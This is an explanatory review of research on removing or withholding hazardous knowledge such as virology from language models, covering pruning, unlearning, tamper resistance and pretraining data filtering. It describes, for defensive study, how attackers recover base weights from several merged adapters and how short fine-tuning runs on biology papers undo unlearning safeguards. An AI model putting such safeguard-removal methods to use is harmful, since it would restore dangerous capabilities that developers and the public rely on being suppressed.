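If fine-tuning leaves the general model largely intact, a developer might instead delete the parts that the job doesn't need, which is called pruning. This would work well if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues investigated why that is often not so. Their odd-or-even task, described earlier, shows how a specialised skill can depend on more basic ones. A network can learn the hard version much more easily if it first learns to handle four groups of four positions, because it then has only four intermediate results to combine. Depth helped, with 27 networks learning the hard version when they had two hidden layers and 19 when they had one. The networks that succeeded typically needed a tenth of the training allowed.

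A narrow skill may need broad training at first but not need everything the network learned from that training afterwards. To test this, researchers trained small networks on two unrelated families of tasks and tried to keep only one of the two skills. They measured how much deleting each neuron affected performance on the wanted task, then deleted the least important neurons first. Even after pruning as far as the wanted task allowed, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill. The result varied with the networks' random starting values, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

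Ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep its skills apart, so one neuron can contribute to several. Michaud and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training:

*R*(*θ*) = Σ_*g* √(Σ_{*i*∈*g*} *θ_i*²).

Each group *g* contains the weights into and out of one neuron. The square root gives the overall size of those weights, and the penalty adds up these sizes across all neurons. This favours turning some neurons off completely over slightly weakening all of them. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with this penalty, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

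This is close to the resource penalty in Drexler's argument, and it had the effect he predicted. It is the best evidence in this group of experiments that specialisation can remove an ability. But the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the result doesn't show that virology would separate from chemistry as neatly.

The same paper compares pruning with distillation and with training a small model from scratch. In one experiment, networks had to recognise only even handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. Pruned networks reached this accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than the alternatives, and only pruning could reliably produce a network with fewer than 25 neurons in its hidden layers. To make small language models for Python code, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained what was left, and compared this with distilling the larger Llama-3.1-8B into new models. For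 a given model size and amount of data, pruning gave clearly better results than distillation or training from scratch.

The comparison favours pruning partly because a pruned model starts with knowledge, while the others start from random weights. This is realistic for a developer that already has a general model, but the pruned model can also inherit knowledge the developer wanted to leave out. Michaud and colleagues did not test their digit and Python models on anything outside the intended job, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They report that deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, once they had retrained the model. It therefore seems unlikely that the model keeps its Python knowledge in a separate set of neurons.

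A later study, *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), tested which other abilities remain after pruning. It used models divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and kept those most useful for translating from English into certain languages. The pruned models retained other languages about as well as the chosen ones and could still translate into English. Since this pruning kept a broad ability to translate, pruning for medicinal chemistry might similarly keep a good deal of neighbouring biology.

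Pruning is a cheaper way for the company to make a good small assistant than distillation into a model with random starting weights. But in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, distillation was the approach that kept the hidden knowledge out of the new model.

### Recovering the general model from several specialised ones

Companies that build on a general model usually want to sell more than one product from it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that doing so can expose the general model even if they never release it.

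A developer can merge an adapter into the general model's weights and release only the merged weights, to stop customers from simply removing the adapter. Before the work of Horwitz and colleagues, developers generally assumed that nobody could separate the two again. Horwitz and colleagues estimated the original weights from several merged models that had started from the same original model.

Researchers recovered an original image classifier from five specialised versions of it. Five versions were also enough to recover Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures from text, using adapters that the public had posted on an online marketplace. The recovered model's pictures were almost identical to the original's. For the language model Mistral-7B, the researchers used 12 versions fine-tuned on example conversations, or 8 that had also been through alignment training, which adjusts a model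 to human preferences. The recovered Mistral gave answers very similar to the original's, so the recovery had largely undone the alignment training.

The attack needed no training data and didn't involve running the models. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Unlike retraining, the attack doesn't require the attacker to know which abilities are missing, because it recovers the whole original model.

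However, the attack works only if the attacker has the weights of several models, so API access is not enough. The models must come from the same original, although the researchers could detect and discard one that didn't. The developer must also have made them with low-rank adapters. Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tuning as an open problem and thought it was probably the hardest case. Biderman and colleagues' measurements suggest why. The changes that full fine-tuning made to the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical adapters, so they were much less constrained.

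In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against the attack. Researchers have since begun to test possible protections, including a scheme in *LoREnc* (2026) for encrypting models and adapters.

For the company with the chemistry assistant, the number of models it releases could matter as much as the safety of each one. Suppose it uses adapters to make eight specialised models from the same general model and lets customers download them. Each model might show no virology knowledge when tested, but someone who collected all eight could potentially reconstruct the general model, including its virology knowledge, within minutes. The company could avoid this attack by hosting the models itself or by distilling each one into new weights.

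## Experiments on removing a capability after training

The company could also try to deliberately remove the model's knowledge of virology. Fine-tuning on chemistry leaves most of a general model's other knowledge in place, sometimes only superficially suppressed. Unlearning targets chosen knowledge directly and costs far less than repeating pretraining without the unwanted texts. Researchers have tested well over a dozen unlearning methods by fine-tuning the treated models as an attacker would. Many of the methods reduce a model's score on tests of dangerous knowledge to roughly the level of guessing, but a small amount of fine-tuning usually restores most of the lost performance. Most of the few models that resisted had lost much of their general ability or had faced only a narrow range of attacks.

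### A proxy test for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. A public list of questions about making biological weapons would itself be useful to attackers, so WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) asks about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

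The team also had 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least in those two models.

A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. Li, Pan and colleagues think a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. But a model may also score low because training has suppressed what it knows, or because unlearning has damaged it so badly that it can hardly answer anything. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

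Researchers still use WMDP scores to measure unlearning, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. Researchers can check that assumption by fine-tuning the model again.

### Disrupting the model's internal values

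As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of internal values, which later layers use to work out the next token. RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, disrupts these values when the text is about a dangerous subject. It trains the model to minimise

*L* = ‖*h*(*x_f*) − *c*·*r*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*x_k*) − *h*₀(*x_k*)‖².

Here *x_f* is a passage the model should forget and *x_k* is one it should keep. *h* gives the internal values at one layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀ gives those of the original model. The first term pulls the values for dangerous text towards *r*, a random direction multiplied by a large number *c*, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the values for ordinary text close to those of the original model, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

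In one version of the paper, the method is called CUT and uses a direction calculated from prompts that describe the model as a novice or an expert. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The researchers also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on a larger model, using one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

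However, the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers wanted to keep. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. They acknowledged that their method does not stop people from teaching an open model the hazardous information again.

Circuit breaking is a related method from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It is meant to interrupt a model that has started to write a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. The training minimises

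*L* = *a* · max(0, cos(*h*(*x_f*), *h*₀(*x_f*))) + *b* · ‖*h*(*x_k*) − *h*₀(*x_k*)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original model represents a harmful passage by the values (3, 4). If training changes them to (4, −3), they are at right angles to the direction that used to lead to a harmful answer, so the cosine is zero and the first term disappears. During training, *a* falls to half its initial size and *b* rises from zero to the same value, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting harmful answers towards preserving ordinary ones.

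Circuit breaking worked well against prompts and similar attacks. Across ten tests, including one with no attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with an average of 38.1% of harmful requests before the treatment and 3.8% after it. Its score for ordinary conversation hardly changed. But none of these tests involved retraining the model.

### Training against a simulated attacker

RMU and circuit breaking adjust how a model behaves at release, and neither takes account of what fine-tuning will do to it afterwards. Henderson and colleagues (2022) tried to do so in *Self-Destructing Models*, using an older and smaller kind of language model. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a harmful task, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attack goes badly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed the idea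 into a method called TAR. Both approaches fit the same general objective: choose weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ · *L*_resist(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ · *L*_keep(*θ*).

The expression attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. *L*_resist is low if the attack has failed, and *L*_keep is low if the released model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

The two methods use different measures of a failed attack. The self-destructing models method maximises the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with a modern language model, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so an attacker who kept going would still have succeeded. TAR instead maximises the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token in dangerous text. With this goal, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

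The researchers built the defence by first applying a simpler safeguard to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then running 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. They tested it with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks raised the model's average biology score on WMDP from 28.1% to 35.2%, while the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. An untreated model scored 70.5%.

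TAR greatly improved tamper resistance, but it also lowered scores on unrelated academic questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three WMDP subjects. The average over 26 attacks also overstates the protection, because a real attacker can try several and keep the best result. TAR was weaker against some attacks that used low-rank adapters, and against some that used learning rates not included in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily.

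*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a forbidden subject hard to learn. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight affects the model's error. If the gradients for virology texts were close to zero, training on those texts would hardly change the model.

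Their method uses units called gates. Part of the gradient for a gate's weights is

*c* · *φ*′(*u*) · *h*,

where *h* is the information entering the gate, *u* is the weighted sum the gate calculates from it, *φ*′(*u*) is the slope of the gate's output curve at that point, and *c* collects the influence of the rest of the network. In the Llama and Qwen models the team used, this slope is about 1.09 when *u* is 2 and about −0.01 when *u* is −6. With everything else equal, a training example would change the weights about ninety times less in the second case.

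The developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and notes which gates respond most. It then returns to the original model and adds a penalty of max(0, *u* − *τ*)² for each of those gates, where *u* is the gate's value and *τ* is a threshold. If *τ* is −6, the penalty is 16 for a gate at −2 and zero for a gate at −7. Other terms in the objective suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

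In practice the seal was only partial. It reduced the average slope at the chosen gates by about a quarter in a model with two billion weights. The researchers also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about fictitious authors, using an extraction score that measures how readily a model reproduces the facts. After five rounds of training on facts the developer had not seen, the largest model, with nine billion weights, scored 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without it. Sealing reduced the score to 45.1% when the developer had the attacker's exact training data, but the company selling the chemistry assistant could not count on having that data.

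### Whether the knowledge was still there

If an attacker trains the assistant on virology and it then answers virology questions, the attacker may simply have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to rule this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. The design is like Zheng and colleagues' test with invented biographies, but Deeb and Roger applied it mostly to real knowledge from pretraining.

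The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. The attacker retrained the models on 628 facts, and the test used another 157. On historical dates, academic questions and a cleaned-up version of WMDP, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

That percentage includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% and guessing gives 25%. A recovery of 88% then means a score of 61.6%, which retains about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had survived.

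In the experiment with historical dates, the researchers increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%. Even then, retraining brought back much of the knowledge the model was supposed to lose.

The unlearning methods worked better on facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never learned these birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so little knowledge can have remained. Retraining again recovered much more after RMU, the third method. The company's general model learned its virology in pretraining, so that knowledge is among the harder kinds to remove. Tests that use only invented facts may make an unlearning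 method look more reliable than it is.

This kind of experiment can show that knowledge remains after unlearning, but a negative result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. The experiment also requires separate facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming. Some of the know-how that worries biosecurity experts is probably closer to a skill.

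### How little fine-tuning it took

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods by using each to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then trying eleven attacks. Five attacks used the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or internal values. The table gives results for the original model and four of the methods. The last column is a score for written conversation.

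| Method | WMDP biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The attackers fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the WMDP collection, so they needed neither the test questions nor a set of dangerous instructions. After the strongest attack, the model unlearned with ELM did as well as the original.

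TAR is the exception in the table, but at least some of this version's low score came from general damage to the model. Che and colleagues found that it often struggled with basic fluency, which the multiple-choice tests in the original TAR paper would not fully reveal. A model in that condition would be hard to sell as a chemistry assistant, though another team might tune TAR more successfully.

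The prompt attacks were less effective against circuit breaking, and the best of them raised the biology score by only two percentage points. Unlearning could therefore be a useful protection against jailbreaks if the company hosts its assistant and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. It would protect a model much less if the weights had leaked, because in the cost model described earlier it would add very little to the thief's cost of restoring the virology knowledge, provided the thief could find suitable biology papers and knew how to fine-tune a model.

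### How the choice of attack changes the result

A defence can look strong in one paper and weak in another. Li, Wang and colleagues tested gradient sealing on Zephyr-7B. After 125 attack steps (about 2,000 training examples), the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4% for the untreated model. This was little better than a model treated with RMU, which scored 34.8%. RMU did slightly better than sealing on two other measures of biology knowledge under attack.

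Yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy from another Zephyr-7B model treated with RMU, and Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks almost completely undid RMU on Llama. The models and settings were not identical, so the results could differ for several reasons. One plausible reason is that Li, Wang and colleagues used a single training setting for their WMDP attacks, while Deeb and Roger tried several and kept the one that recovered the most accuracy. If an attack is too weak to defeat RMU, a new method's resistance to it is not strong evidence that the method works.

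Representation noising (RepNoise) is meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult by turning the relevant internal values into noise. Deeb and Roger had to search a wider range of training settings than they had with other methods, but they then reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A developer who had stopped after a few failed attacks could have concluded that the defence worked.

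*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined this kind of evaluation. Che and colleagues list it among the studies that used small fine-tuning attacks to bring back suppressed abilities. Circuit breaking, which had done so well against prompts, was the least resistant to fine-tuning of three methods in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests of refusal. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate of harmful requests to 84.8% for a model with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training and 63.9% for TAR.

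In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute concluded that a few dozen training examples could undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes. Work from 2026 gives little reason to revise that judgement. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Gradient sealing did withstand far more than a few dozen examples, but so did RMU in the same experiment. Revising the 2025 judgement would require evidence that sealing also survives the more varied attacks that have defeated RMU.

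### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

These methods all start from weights that contain the unwanted knowledge. Lee and colleagues, whose Korean experiment showed that two models can give the same answers but retain different knowledge, instead trained a new model from random weights. They first suppressed the knowledge in the old model with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained the new model to imitate it. This could remove the knowledge rather than only suppress it, because knowledge that no longer shows in the old model's outputs should not pass to the new one.

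The researchers tested the idea on small language models, where the unwanted ability was either Korean or multiplication and division. They tried three unlearning methods, with and without the extra distillation, and then fine-tuned each model for up to 500 steps to restore the lost ability. The distilled models relearned it much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases they were almost as slow as models trained from the start without the unwanted material.

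The distilled model's resistance to retraining depended on how well the first stage had suppressed the capability. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the original model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best of the other methods, and the model distilled after RMU was less resistant to retraining. A developer would therefore need to suppress virology thoroughly before distilling the model.

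Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) *θ*_unlearned + *α* *β* *N*,

where *N* is random noise and *β* sets its strength. If *α* is 0, the weights stay as they were. If *α* and *β* are both 1, only noise remains and the model starts from nothing. At *α* = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and receives some noise. More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to restore, but the repair then takes longer.

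At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But even 60% of the cost of retraining a leading general model could be hundreds of millions of dollars. The method makes more sense for a company that already plans to distil a small chemistry assistant, because unlearning virology first would add little to the cost.

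The main experiments used models with about 100 million weights, far smaller than most commercial ones. Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO improved resistance on WMDP, which is closer to the company's problem. Of the approaches in these studies, distillation after unlearning has the strongest evidence of removing an ability. It still needs testing on large models, against attackers who are free to choose their methods.

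### When the developer attacks its own model

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can still test what happens when they fail. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI acted as an attacker and fine-tuned the model for harm before releasing it.

The unlearning experiments tested whether a safeguard survives, whereas this test estimates how dangerous the model could become, on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguard. If the model is still of little use to an attacker after determined fine-tuning, the developer has less reason to worry about the safeguard. But the estimate covers only what the developer's own team achieved, and an outsider might later have better data or a more effective training method.

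Such tests seem to have been uncommon. A month before OpenAI's paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers thoroughly evaluated their models with the safeguards removed. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include attacks that modified the model. The UK AI Security Institute considers worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release.

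The company could run the same kind of test on its chemistry assistant, even if it planned to keep the weights on its own servers. It could ask a trusted team to restore the assistant's virology capability and record the resources this took. It could then give the team the same resources to improve an open-weight model, to check whether stealing the assistant would help an attacker.

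## Experiments on keeping a capability out from the start

The unlearning studies all began with a model that had already learned the unwanted subject. A developer can instead leave the subject out of the pretraining text, which leaves an attacker much less to recover from the weights. Models made this way resist fine-tuning far better than unlearned ones, and the filtering takes little compute. But filtering only helps if the developer has not yet trained the model. The company's general model was already trained on virology, so the company would have to pretrain a second model as the basis for its chemistry assistant.

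### How to filter 410 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on the biology that WMDP covers. Their main body of pretraining text contained about 410 million web documents, too many to check individually with a large language model, so they ran a quick keyword search over all of them and used a slower classifier only on the documents it flagged.

To make the keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract scientific terms from about 15,000 research papers on the unwanted topics, then check that each term suggested a biological risk by itself. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses", "interferon response" and "inactivated vaccine". The search flagged any document that contained two or more of them, which came to 8.42% of the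 web documents, or roughly 35 million.

The list flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. When the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents were about the unwanted topics.

The classifier was meant to keep some of the harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. It was a version of ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the examples of unwanted knowledge came from scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training examples. They set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. With a 50% threshold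 instead, the two stages together removed less than 1% of the web documents.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more examples of following instructions. In both phases, the strong filter removed everything the keyword search flagged. The weak filter did the same for the web documents but used the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

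The table compares the filtered models with one trained on all the data. In the second column, the model is given the question with four possible answers and chooses one. In the third, it is given only the question, and the researchers measure which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | Dual-use biology, options shown | Dual-use biology, options hidden | General academic test (MMLU) |
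|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

These scores come from stricter versions of WMDP. On the original biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all answered about a third of the questions correctly from the answer choices alone. The researchers dropped that third from the multiple-choice test. They also checked whether the filtered models scored poorly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Extra training on questions from other subjects raised the scores of an unfiltered and a filtered model by about two percentage points each, so the gap remained.

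The filter took its keywords from papers in the same collection that was used to write the WMDP questions. A company worried about a real pathogen would have to guess which knowledge mattered, so its filter would probably match the dangerous material less closely.

### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the unwanted biology for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the paper reports that filtering outperformed existing safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. In Che and colleagues' experiments, 16 steps had been enough to undo the best unlearning methods.

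However, O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, and they don't report that the models recovered at that point. Recovery under this attack could take much more training. A better attack might also need less, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule that out. One attack that altered the models' internal values did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, although it failed when the options were hidden.

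Filtering also solved the problem of the drug firm that accidentally restores a model's virology knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology did not change their scores on dual-use biology. The same training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

The attack was cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $140 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. The researchers say that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That figure includes the experts' work on the test itself, so it is only a loose guide to what an attacker would spend. In the cost model described earlier, filtering would make restoring virology capability more expensive mainly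 because of the price of data and expertise, and computing would add little.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the true facts even harder to learn. They used a language model to rewrite the unwanted papers with errors, then mixed the false versions into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on dual-use biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

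### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the summary of a particular research paper. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the summary. Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to understand a paragraph about it.

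Adding circuit breakers to filtered models made them resist answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore protect against different things, and combining them also improved resistance to some other attacks. But every defence failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. The researchers note that a person who can search for the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is stronger when the attacker needs a single fact than when a project draws on hundreds of papers, because a model that can find and combine them would save a lot of work.

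A company that hosts its model could make use of this weakness. The researchers suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is serving trusted users. For example, the company could give all its customers an assistant without virology knowledge, and attach a virology library only for an approved antiviral laboratory.

### Filtering words instead of documents

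A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

Their measurements show that whole documents are a poor unit for filtering. A document classifier marked 18% of the web pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Only 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens. Models can learn from small amounts of scattered text. GPT-2, which Radford had earlier worked on, learned some basic French from French phrases scattered through English pages.

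The method has two versions, and in both a small classifier first classifies each token as medical or not. In loss masking, the model still sees the medical tokens as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to become equally bad at predicting medical text. They define a slowdown, which amounts to

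slowdown = *C* / *C*₀(*L*).

*C* is the computing used to train the filtered model, *L* is its prediction error on medical text, and *C*₀(*L*) is the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

The slowdown is easier to picture as a difference in model size. The researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with around 330 million (1.8 billion / √30). A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 22 million weights. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold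 figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models that the researchers compared.

The slowdown grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as both got larger. The effect was also obvious in conversation. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food, while one trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Knowledge of biology declined slightly, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge outside it.

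A slowdown of 7,000 describes what the model lacks at release, not how much more fine-tuning an attacker needs. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. Token removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, although their slowdowns differed by a factor of more than 200.

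Filtering was roughly ten times less effective when it started only after 40% of pretraining, so filtering just the last phase of training is no substitute for filtering from the beginning. Even small rates of error in the labels made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then loses some general ability.

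After the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, those trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though they had learned less about medicine, and still answered ordinary requests. This would be useful for the chemistry assistant, which should decline virology questions rather than make up answers. But the token-filtered models were worse at telling one area of medicine from another, so a company could probably not rely on such a model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses while answering questions about other infections.

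### Adding suppression during pretraining

Filtering takes away the unwanted material but does nothing to oppose whatever the model can still learn about the subject from the rest. DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, uses some of the removed documents to push in the other direction. In simplified form, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*(kept text)

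suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *c* *η* ∇*L*(removed text).

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *L* is the prediction error and ∇*L* is its gradient. *η* sets the step size and *c* sets the strength of suppression. The ordinary step makes the model better at predicting the kept text, and the suppression step makes it worse at predicting the removed text.

The researchers removed documents, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20% of the text. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression, with one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps. The suppression steps added about 2% to the computation. The table shows how many PubMed tokens each model then needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

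| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13m tokens | 0.39m tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12m tokens | 0.47m tokens | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12m tokens | 1.58m tokens | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10m tokens | 2.09m tokens | 20.4 |

The timing of the suppression seems essential. Applying the same kind of step to a finished model with 521 million weights made the capability only 1.06 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, compared with 13.5 times when the steps took place during pretraining.

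A ratio of 20 sounds like strong protection, but it multiplies a very small number. The largest model had about 20 tokens of pretraining text per weight:

20 × 1.03 billion = 20.6 billion tokens.

The attacker's share of that is

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so DETER raised the number of steps from two or three to about 51, or 2.09 million tokens. If medical papers are as long as those in the WMDP biology collection, at about 6,200 tokens each, that is fewer than 350 papers, which anyone with the weights could train on.

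The increase with size is more encouraging, but it is too early to extrapolate to commercial models. The researchers trained each model only once, changed the suppression strength for the largest one and tested no model with more than 1.03 billion weights.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a smaller advantage for token filtering. At 1.03 billion weights, it took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, compared with nine times in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The two studies used models of different sizes, and Glarou and Jaggi's document filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test, which left less for token filtering to improve.

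### What counts as recovery

Predicting PubMed text is only a rough measure of medical knowledge, so Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions. The table shows the results for models with 521 million weights, before the attack and at the point where each one matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The last two columns show how much higher each model's prediction error on the correct answers was than the unfiltered model's.

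| Method | PubMed tokens used | Extra error before | Extra error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12m | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18m | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16m | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 1.58m | 5.33 | 2.32 |

An extra error of 1.54 means the model gives each token of a correct answer roughly a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. The model with document filtering was slightly worse at medical questions after the attack than before it, even though it had supposedly recovered. It had apparently learned to imitate the prose of medical papers without learning their content. RMU added a great deal of error, but almost all of it disappeared.

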